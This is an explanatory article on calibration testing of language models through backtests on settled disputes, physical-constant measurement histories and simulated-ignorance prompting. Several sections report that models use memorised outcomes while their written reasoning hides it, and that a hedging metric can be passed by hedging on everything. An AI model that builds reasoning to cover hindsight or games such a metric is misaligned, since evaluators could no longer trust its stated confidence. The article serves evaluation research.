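# Testing AI confidence on disputes that have since been settled

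## Using settled disputes to test stated confidence

Calibration is the match between the confidence a forecaster states and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service is well calibrated, rain falls on about 80% of the days to which it gives an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to language models such as ChatGPT, which can attach probabilities to claims. Checking calibration requires both the stated probabilities and the correct answers. The answers are available for exam questions and last month's weather, but not for claims that scientists, judges or the public still dispute, such as some about diet.

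Some researchers try to test stated confidence without using known answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a paper on automated audits of language models, includes a test that counts hedging words in a model's replies on contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse. Under this test, a well-calibrated model should hedge at least 67% of the time. The test measures only how the model phrases its replies, so a model that hedges on everything passes, however poor its judgement.

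Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on open questions that it might settle by itself. At their request, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, choosing only conjectures that it thought it could prove or disprove with a probability of 50% or more, and stated that probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. It solved nine of the 87 problems that survived an audit, or 10.3%, against an average stated probability of 61.7%. It solved three of the eight to which it had given a probability between 80% and 89%. The model greatly overestimated its ability to solve these problems. Its judgment of whether the conjectures are true is a separate matter, which the study could not score for the 75 problems still open at the end.

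The remaining approach is to take a question that people once disputed and have since settled, keep the outcome from the model, ask it for a probability, and score that against what people now accept. Forecasting researchers call this a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving a system the knowledge available at some past date and having it forecast events between that date and the present. Paleka and colleagues would rather ask about the future and wait for the outcome, but for a scientific dispute that can take decades.

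### Two scores

The usual score for a set of probabilities comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability of "yes" and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if not. The Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double today's.

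Under this score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is q but writes down p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the requirement that, among predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite set of answers can test that at every value of p. ECE therefore sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each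 group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Ten invented forecasts on ten settled claims illustrate both scores.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| D | 0.9 | false | 0.81 |
| E | 0.7 | true | 0.09 |
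| F | 0.7 | true | 0.09 |
| G | 0.7 | false | 0.49 |
| H | 0.6 | true | 0.16 |
| I | 0.6 | false | 0.36 |
| J | 0.6 | false | 0.36 |

The last column adds up to 2.39 over ten claims, so the Brier score is 0.239. Claim D, a confident mistake, accounts for about a third of it. For the ECE, the 90% group has three right out of four (a gap of 0.15), the 70% group two out of three (0.033) and the 60% group one out of three (0.267). Weighting these gaps by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.15.

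A forecaster who answers 60% to all ten claims, six of which are true, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, almost the same as before. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the claims. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election among 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, is far more useful despite being worse calibrated. A model can also be poorly calibrated but still partly distinguish between claims. In the conjecture study, the model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than always answering 50%, and its ECE was 0.513, yet it gave a randomly chosen solved problem a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

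### When a dispute counts as settled

A question is contested on a given date if informed people with access to the same evidence disagree about it. It is settled once the relevant community, such as a scientific field, a court or the public, treats one answer as given. Its resolution is the event or agreement that people regard as settling it, along with its date. Unlike elections, disputes rarely resolve on a known day.

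Disputes can also end without anyone having found the truth. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, distinguishes controversies that end in a final resolution from those that end without reaching either resolution or truth. People may stop arguing because the evidence settled the question, or because they got tired or their opponents retired. A backtest that treats all endings alike will sometimes score a model against an answer that was never established.

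Deciding when a dispute was settled is also a judgement. Parascandola (2001), in *Cigarettes and the US Public Health Service in the 1950s*, notes that the standard turning point for smoking and lung cancer is 1964, when the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that heavy cigarette smoking causes the disease. But the Surgeon General and scientists at the Public Health Service had reached that conclusion as early as 1957. A tester who uses the 1964 date could fairly give a model everything published up to 1963, including the government's own statement of the answer. Using 1957 instead would mean withholding that statement, which makes the question much harder.

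Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to measure consensus from citations instead of expert judgement. According to The Conversation, scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, so the literature on an undecided question falls into separate clusters that merge as agreement forms. Shwed and Bearman tested the method on claims that were by then accepted, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and on two they classed as currently contested, that mobile phones cause cancer and that vaccines are linked to autism. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method does not separate positive citations from the rest. In their reply, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman describe the vaccine research as a flat pattern, in which scientists keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. A question can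 therefore be contested in public long after specialists have settled it, and the tester has to decide whose disagreement counts.

Mathematics has the clearest resolutions of any field, but it is still easy to get the status of a question wrong. Khaitan and colleagues audited their list of supposedly open conjectures and found five that the model had described as open but that published work had already solved.

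### Evans's proposal

In a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, AI researcher Owain Evans described a way to run such tests over long stretches of history. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text (and perhaps images) from before a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. Evans had two scientific uses in mind for these models.

The first is backtesting forecasters. A model trained only on data up to 2019 would have no information about the pandemic or the wars and economic shocks that followed, so researchers could test how well it forecasts events up to 2024. Evans was mainly interested in whether it could predict the next step once evidence of the pandemic began to accumulate, since human forecasters often went wrong in that first year. He did not expect it to foresee the pandemic from nothing. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, endorsed the idea because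 it would allow backtests over many years.

The other use is rediscovery. Evans suggested training a model up to 1989 and checking whether it can reinvent the web, quantum computing, blockchains or behavioural economics. For a harder test, he suggested going back to 1600, before Newton's laws and probability theory. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, made a similar proposal with a 1930 cutoff and sensibly added that the people who question the model must also avoid words and ideas from after the cutoff, because a prompt can give the answer away. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the earlier BACON programs, which fitted equations to numerical data and recovered forms of well-known scientific laws. Such tests show whether a machine can produce an idea, but they don't measure calibration unless someone also asks for a probability beforehand.

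Evans argues that training on ordinary text teaches a model to imitate text, true or false, so a system meant to hold accurate and calibrated beliefs needs what he calls gold standard examples of good judgement to learn from and be tested on. He names three sources: human judges who rate the model's answers, algorithms that can compute whether an answer is good (as a program can work out who won a game of chess), and historical data. On a live dispute, human judges disagree and no algorithm can compute the answer, which leaves historical data. But this data records what people later came to say, so it is a proxy ground truth, a stand-in for the true answer.

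The practical obstacles are large. Evans estimated that training a state-of-the-art model would take perhaps 50 trillion words of text and cost more than $200 million. Scientific papers, encyclopedias and statistics survive well from earlier decades, but everyday conversation does not, and much of the practical engineering knowledge of 1800 was never written down. Some leakage, meaning information from after the cutoff that gets into the training data, is unavoidable because later generations chose which texts to keep, though Evans thought a low level would be acceptable. To stretch the supply of text, he suggested training a weak model on clean old documents and having it write paraphrases to train a stronger one.

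Training only on older text is one of three ways to keep an outcome from a model:

- Testers can use questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training text is supposed to contain nothing), as *FutureSim* (2026) does with 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026.
- They can tell a model that knows the outcome to answer as if it did not, although *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) and *The Memorization Problem* (2025) both report that such instructions do not work.
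- They can train a vintage model, and some now exist, including the one with a 1930 boundary in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

### The inference from settled to open questions

Suppose a model does well on a backtest of old disputes. Someone who concludes that its 80% on a live dispute deserves trust is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The model does not know the outcome.
2. The later consensus or ruling is right.
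3. Settled questions resemble open ones in whatever makes the model right or wrong.
4. There are enough independent questions.

Therefore the model's stated confidence on open questions is about as reliable as its confidence on the settled ones.

If a model learned the outcome in training, the backtest measures memory. This can also make the model look underconfident. One that recalls every answer but always states 80% confidence gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04 but an ECE of 0.20. Published training cutoffs give only partial protection. Paleka and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, though they allow that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. FutureSearch warns that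 small later updates to a model could add more recent news, but has never seen this in its own tests. Questions also become unusable as new models are trained. Ye, Dineen and colleagues, who built a backtest called Hindcast in 2026, point out that the answer to a question about the future for last year's models is in the training data of this year's.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the year of the test can infer that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could only have resolved by 2025 if she had died. Collections of old disputes probably have a similar problem. The disputes that people remember and write down may well be those in which the established view lost, so a model could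 gain points by always siding against the established view.

When the consensus is wrong, the score measures agreement with later opinion. Even random errors in the answer key distort the score. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong and a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each claim in a batch. The model will match the key on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them and look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that looks up how news questions turned out, and those questions are easier to settle than moral disputes. Errors that the model shares with the community are worse, because they raise its score. A model that has absorbed the prejudices of its sources will look calibrated against a consensus with the same prejudices.

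The third premise is that a result on settled disputes also holds for live ones, and a good score on the settled disputes does nothing to support it. Similar assumptions are common in machine learning. Guo and colleagues studied ways to correct a network's confidence using held-out examples, and assumed that those examples and the final test come from the same distribution. Settled and live disputes may not. A dispute settles when decisive evidence turns up, or when one side was weak to begin with, so the ones still open after fifty years could be harder in a way that makes a model right less often when it states 80% confidence. If so, the backtest is accurate about the settled questions and misleading about the open ones.

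Luck has a large effect on scores when there are few questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to ten claims will get six or fewer right about one time in eight. In the table above, changing claim C from true to false moves the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.319 and the ECE from 0.15 to 0.25. Adding questions helps only if they are independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 who treats the coming US presidential election as already decided and answers every question about 2025 politics to match. That forecaster has about an even chance of an excellent score, even on a large set of questions, because most of the answers depend on the election. The conjectures were not all independent either, since one argument solved three linked problems and another solved two.

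## Physical constants: stated uncertainties against later values

Physicists have unintentionally been producing data for this kind of test for more than a century. When they measure a physical constant, such as the speed of light or the charge of the electron, they publish a value with a margin of error. Once others have measured the constant far more precisely, anyone can check whether the new value falls inside the old margin. Specialists also combine the best measurements of their day into recommended values, a practice that the American physicist Raymond Birge began in 1929, according to *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019). Together, these publications form a dated record of what physicists believed and how sure they were.

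### Interval coverage and the standardised deviation

A typical result has the form A ± Δ, where A is the measured value and Δ its standard uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution, the range A ± Δ has a 68% chance of containing the true value, and A ± 1.96Δ a 95% chance. The coverage of a set of such ranges is the share that contain the true value. Physicists whose 95% ranges contain the true value only 80% of the time are overconfident.

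The standardised deviation measures how badly a single result missed. It is the error divided by the stated uncertainty:

x = (a − A) / Δ

Here a is the true value or, in practice, a later and much more precise one. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, gives the mass of the electron as an example. The recommended value in 1961 was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV/c². In 1990 it was 0.51099906, with an uncertainty almost 50 times smaller. The difference is about 0.000023, so the standardised deviation is 3.3. The 95% range from 1961 ended at about 0.510990, below the 1990 value. If errors were normally distributed, a deviation at least this large would happen about once in 1,000 measurements.

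Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be 0.6% off. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, put this at three standard deviations, so his stated uncertainty must have been about 0.2%. Millikan had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment could not have exposed this systematic error, because the same figure went into every calculation. An uncertainty based only on the scatter of a laboratory's own readings leaves out such errors. In 1961 Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, complained that calculated errors had little to do with real ones.

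### How often the ranges missed

In a 1986 study, since reprinted, Henrion and Fischhoff examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants. They used two measures of coverage. The interquartile index is the share of true values that fall inside the range that should contain 50% of them. The surprise index is the share that fall outside the range that should contain 98%, so it should be 2%. They concluded that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors, and compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge probabilities.

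Shlyakhter extended this work to nuclear and particle physics. He paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one, keeping only pairs in which the new uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the old, so he could treat the new value as true. He also dropped deviations of ten or more as probable blunders. This left 79 pairs for elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. Between 15% and 30% of the deviations exceeded 2, compared with about 5% for normal errors, so ranges that should have covered the true value 95% of the time covered it 70% to 85% of the time.

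Experience did not seem to help physicists much in judging how wrong their measurements might be. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), a companion chapter, followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over the years, but the standardised deviations (errors divided by stated uncertainties) did not.

The largest study is by the physicist David Bailey. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He needed no true value, because he compared every measurement with every other measurement of the same quantity:

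z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their uncertainties. For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so z is 2. Bailey also analysed a smaller set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants, including the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant. The table gives the share of pairs that differ by more than 1, 2, 5 and 10 combined uncertainties. The last column gives the value of z that 95% of pairs stay within.

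| Data | Beyond 1 | Beyond 2 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 | 95% of pairs within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% | almost none | 1.96 |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |

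The physicists' stated uncertainties predict small differences between values much better than large ones. For the constants, 58% of pairs agree within one combined uncertainty, when 68% should. But 7.8% differ by more than five combined uncertainties, when fewer than one in a million should. Checking only the 68% ranges would make physicists look a little overconfident and would miss the large errors almost entirely. Similarly, a test of only a model's 70% claims could find that they hold up fairly well and miss that its 99% claims do not.

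Bailey found that the differences fit a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution in the middle but falls off much more slowly. In its tails, the chance of a difference larger than z shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/z^ν, and the fitted values of ν ran from about 1.6 to 3.5. If ν is 2, doubling z only cuts the chance to about a quarter. Old or careless work does not explain the large differences, since 93% of the laboratory comparisons were less than 16 years old and some of the worst misses came from leading institutions. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of the gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The cause, a wrong assumption about part of the apparatus, took eight years to find.

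The gravitational constant also strongly affects the result for the constants. It supplies 89 of the 320 measurements, and when Bailey left it out, ν rose from 1.8 to 3.2, which means noticeably fewer extreme disagreements. The 3.2 is a rough estimate because it rests on only six constants. Even in physics, a few hundred measurements may address only a handful of independent questions.

### Clustering around published values

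Bailey's method cannot detect an error that all the measurements share, and physicists have made such errors. In the 1930s, *Time* magazine reported the result of Albert Michelson's last speed-of-light experiment, which his colleagues finished after his death. The figure was 186,270.75 miles per second, almost 14 miles per second below the results of ten years before. In kilometres that is about 299,774 per second, some 19 below today's value, whereas the older figure was within about 4 of it. Other measurements still agreed with the newer, less accurate figure. According to *Escape from Zanzibar*, an article on precision in measurement, the results of 1935 to 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below the one physicists now accept.

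The article calls this a bandwagon effect, the tendency of experiments from the same period to agree. It can happen without dishonesty. Bailey points out that researchers whose result differs sharply from earlier ones look hard for a mistake before publishing, and editors and referees press them to. A result that matches expectations gets less scrutiny, so its errors are more likely to survive. In his data, physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which he attributes to shared expectations or methods. He found no such pattern in medicine.

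Measurements that cluster around a wrong value mislead anyone who uses later agreement as the answer key. A tester in 1941 who scored earlier measurements of the speed of light against the latest consensus would have marked the results of the 1920s as about 20 km/s wrong, although they were closer to the true value than the consensus was. Henrion and Fischhoff give another example from particle physics. Before 1973, six measurements of a parameter that describes CP violation, a small violation of symmetry, agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found an experimental cause when Henrion and Fischhoff wrote.

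### Widening today's error bars

People who recommend values for the physical constants have long had to combine conflicting measurements. *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data* (Taylor, 1981) compares several ways of doing this, using the data behind the 1973 recommended values. Such methods help when laboratories disagree, but they would not have corrected the accepted speed of light in 1941, when laboratories agreed on a wrong value.

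Shlyakhter proposed using the record of past errors instead. He assumed that the real uncertainty is t times the stated one, where t is at least 1 and varies from one measurement to the next. A parameter u describes how much t varies, and the tester picks the u that best fits old results and their later corrections. If u is 0, the errors are normal. For u of 1 or more, the chance that a standardised deviation exceeds x (for x of 3 or more) is approximately

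exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The physical measurements fitted a u of about 1, which widens the 95% range from A ± 1.96Δ to A ± 3.8Δ. The wider range would have included the 1990 value of the electron's mass. Population projections by the United Nations and energy projections by the US government fitted a u of about 3, which gives a 95% range of about A ± 8Δ. A wider range is more likely to include the true value but is less informative, which Grégis describes as a choice between safety and precision.

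Shlyakhter also applied the correction where he had no record of past errors. One published model projected a sea-level rise of 33 cm by 2050, with an uncertainty of 32 cm, and gave a rise of more than 150 cm a chance of about five in a million. Shlyakhter used the u of 1 from physics and raised that chance to 1.8%, about 3,400 times higher. He argued that policymakers should use the larger number. Almost all of the increase comes from assuming that climate modellers misjudge their uncertainty at least as badly as physicists do. This is plausible, but he had no climate data to check it.

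He was more cautious about studies that linked leukaemia to electromagnetic fields at work. Their results were spread about as widely as errors in physics, so ordinary hidden errors could have produced the apparent risk. He called it premature to conclude that they had, and said researchers should first examine similar studies in which there was known to be no real risk. That standard is sensible and applies equally to sea level.

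Neither of Shlyakhter's papers reports a test of the correction on later revisions. Such a test would fit u to old data, use it to widen the ranges of a newer set of values, and then count how many of the next values fell inside. The data for one existed by 1990, when Taylor and Cohen's *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* reported new results that cut the uncertainties of the 1986 recommended values by a factor of 5 to 7, enough to meet Shlyakhter's rule for treating a new value as true. A longer test could use the latest recommended set, in Mohr, Newell and colleagues' *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), which is based on data up to the end of 2022. In the energy data, projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 had very similar patterns of error, so a u fitted to the first would have suited the other two. But all three projected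 the same year, so one surprise in the energy market could have thrown them all off.

Bailey's results are a partial check on Shlyakhter's. Bailey found that 95% of differences fell within 3.7 combined uncertainties in particle physics, 4.0 in nuclear physics and 3.5 in medicine, all close to Shlyakhter's 3.8, but the range for physical constants was 7.2. This isn't an independent test, since both men used published particle data and Bailey compared pairs of measurements. Shlyakhter's formula also predicts too few extreme deviations. With u at 1, it predicts that fewer than 0.05% will exceed 10, but Bailey found 0.4% in particle physics and 0.9% in nuclear physics. Shlyakhter had removed deviations of ten or more before fitting his curve, and Bailey criticises earlier studies of this kind for leaving out data.

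### What a dispute between theories lacks

Physical constants are an unusually good case for a backtest. The physicists could not have known the later value, so the test measures their judgement, although they did know the earlier published values. The answers are numbers, so a tester can measure how far off an estimate was. In a dispute between two theories, the outcome shows that someone who gave 90% to the losing theory was wrong, but not by how much.

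There are also thousands of quantities to score, so luck matters much less than it would with a short list of settled scientific controversies.

Physicists also keep measuring constants after they agree on a value. Bailey estimates that uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years, and that those of the constants shrink twice as fast. A wrong value is therefore likely to be discovered, as one was for the speed of light, but until then it distorts the scores of everyone measured against it. A few constants no longer need measuring because their values are now fixed by definition. The speed of light is defined as 299,792.458 km/s, which *Scientific Method, Statistical Method, Speed of Light*, a paper on statistics, describes as "knowing the answer". The Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2025) also lists the electron's charge as a defined value. In medicine,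 later studies are less useful for checking earlier numerical results, because a new study typically has a larger uncertainty than the best earlier one. After a dispute between theories ends, researchers often stop testing the losing side, so a mistaken verdict can last.

Finally, physicists recorded the uncertainty in their measurements at the time. Scientists who argued over theories rarely gave probabilities for them, so a tester has to get estimates from someone else afterwards. By then, almost every possible source, including most language models, has been exposed to the outcome of the dispute.

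## Asking a modern model to ignore how a dispute ended

The easiest way to hide an outcome from a language model is simulated ignorance, in which a tester instructs a current model to use only what people knew on some past date. If this worked, testers could use any settled dispute as a test question without training a separate model on older text. In experiments so far it has worked only partly, and it will probably work least well on famous disputes.

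### Forecasting questions from before and after the cutoff

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from past tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' knowledge cutoffs ran from April 2024 to January 2025. 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen them. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without writing out their reasoning.

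A model that set aside what it knew should score about the same on the earlier and later questions. The researchers therefore subtracted its average Brier score on the earlier questions from its average on the later ones. A positive gap means the model did better on the earlier questions, whose answers it already had. The instruction closed 48% of this gap.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The remaining gap was 0.010 for business and 0.111 for geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn the outcomes too deeply for an instruction to suppress them.

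Asking for written reasoning did not shrink the gap that remained under the instruction. Three of the nine models were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. When models answered directly, the gap was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces (the written reasoning) contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, according to an automated audit that agreed with human annotators on 94% of a small sample. A tester who finds no slips in the traces may therefore still be scoring the model's memory of how the dispute ended.

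Some answers obviously relied on hindsight. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. For other answers, it is impossible to tell from the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires are rare, but a good forecaster without hindsight could have written the same thing.

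Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning teaches models to build respectable arguments for answers they already have. That may be right, but the reasoning group included flagship models such as GPT-5.1, while the other group included a small open model, so the explanation may instead be that larger models remember more.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this against Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. The two sets were therefore about equally hard for them. The models scored 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The paper labels the 0.11 as a score with the instruction, but the resulting gap of 0.13 is nearly twice the gap it reports for instructed models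 elsewhere, so the 0.11 is probably the score without the instruction. Either way, the gap among people is much smaller.

The human comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the model would have to forecast. People forecast each question soon after it opened, but a model that obeyed the instruction would forecast every question from January 2023. That is at least two years ahead for the later questions and a little over a year at most for the earlier ones, so some gap would remain even if the model obeyed perfectly.

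Comparing models on identical questions rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a difference in their scores. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 were settled after GPT-5.1's cutoff (September 2024) but before DeepSeek-V3.2's (January 2025). GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek scored 0.136.

The weakness of this check is that the two models differ in training data and design, and only GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model. On questions whose answers neither could have known, they scored 0.21 and 0.23, so DeepSeek is not generally the better forecaster. But DeepSeek's training data included more news from late 2024, which would help it even if none of that news contained an answer.

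This second kind of advantage can be large. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061. That is close to the 0.064 that remained for the non-reasoning models, although Zhang and Stadie used different questions and measured scores relative to a crowd's forecasts. They prove that a tester cannot separate skill, recent background knowledge and leakage using a model's scores alone, even with unlimited questions.

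Their remedy is to use outside information, such as the exact training cutoff. Background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there points to leakage. Li and colleagues report such jumps, of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff. This is better evidence than the overall gap, though it rests on quarterly averages. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump when they compared four other models with controls, but that comparison could not reliably detect jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. A separate test using archived forecasts found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. Leakage clearly gets past the instruction, but 52% is only a rough estimate of how much.

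### Asking for what nobody could have known

Testers can also look for leakage directly, without comparing two sets of questions. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) defines lookahead bias as a correlation between a model's predictions and the part of the outcome that was unpredictable at the time. A forecaster using only the information available then cannot produce this correlation, so it must come from later information.

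Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019, told it to consider only information up to the call, and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction removed less than half of even the most obvious leaks. Other leaks were less obvious. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the forecasts for 2020, but in only 2.2% when the model used calls from 2018 to forecast 2019.

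Their other test used 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Economists usually treat very close elections as coin tosses. Llama 2 was given the two candidates' biographies and told to use only information from before election day. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. Biographies updated after the election could give away the result, so some of this accuracy may come from the prompt instead of the model's memory.

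Hiding the subject of the question did not help much either. GPT-4 still identified the company behind 70% of a sample of earnings calls when the company's name was removed, and 61% when its products were removed as well. Masking would probably help even less with a scientific dispute, because anyone who knows the dispute's history could recognize it from a fair summary of the evidence.

Sarkar and Vafa stress that a positive result on their tests proves leakage, but a negative one does not rule it out. A similar test would work for physical constants. A model that is supposed to use only the physics of 1941 should give a speed of light about 17 km/s too low, as physicists did then. If it gives today's value, it is using later information, but if it gives the old value, it may still contain the new one.

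### Playing a historical figure

A tester could tell a model that it is Charles Darwin in 1882, instead of telling it to ignore everything after that year. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether role-playing changes what a model internally treats as true or only what it writes.

The researchers used truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They tested 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each, they collected claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through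 a luminiferous aether.

With only a prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, but its internal scores barely changed. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers written in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When researchers asked "Are you sure?", the fine-tuned model defended those false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the character's beliefs that are still true. The model often stayed in character while giving up the character's belief.

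A more intensive method, training the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, had a larger effect. It raised the internal scores by 0.124, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The model also denied modern truths much more often. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and they did not ask the characters for probabilities. Still, their results suggest that a model prompted to answer as Darwin still represents the modern answer as true when it states a probability.

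### What to expect for a famous scientific dispute

None of these experiments tested simulated ignorance on a historical scientific dispute, so what follows is an inference. If geopolitical outcomes are hard to suppress because they are heavily covered, the outcomes of famous disputes should be at least as hard to suppress. Textbooks, health warnings and encyclopedias state that smoking causes lung cancer, and many other texts take it for granted. On this reasoning, telling a model to ignore the outcome would close no more of the gap than the 33% it closed for geopolitics, and perhaps less. Results for obscure disputes among specialists might be closer to those for the business questions, but such disputes would be harder to find and to date.

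*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that prompted cutoffs succeeded about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. In a scientific dispute, the outcome's effects on a model's judgment are mostly indirect. A model can easily avoid mentioning that a theory won, but the outcome also affects which experiments seem important and which objections seem weak.

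Reasoning models did far better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, against about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. This seems to contradict the reasoning models' larger gaps on the forecasting questions, but the two tests measured different things. A model can work out the correct period answer to the Olympics question, whereas an open question has no correct probability to work out. The indirect test also counted any change of answer as a success.

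Even slight recall of the outcome would distort the score. Suppose a model would forecast probability p without remembering the outcome y, and memory moves its forecast a fraction w of the way towards y. The error shrinks from (p − y) to (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score falls from (p − y)² to (1 − w)²(p − y)². If p is 0.3 and the claim is true (y = 1), the score without recall is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves to 0.65 and the score falls to 0.12, so the model gets 75% of the improvement that full recall would give.

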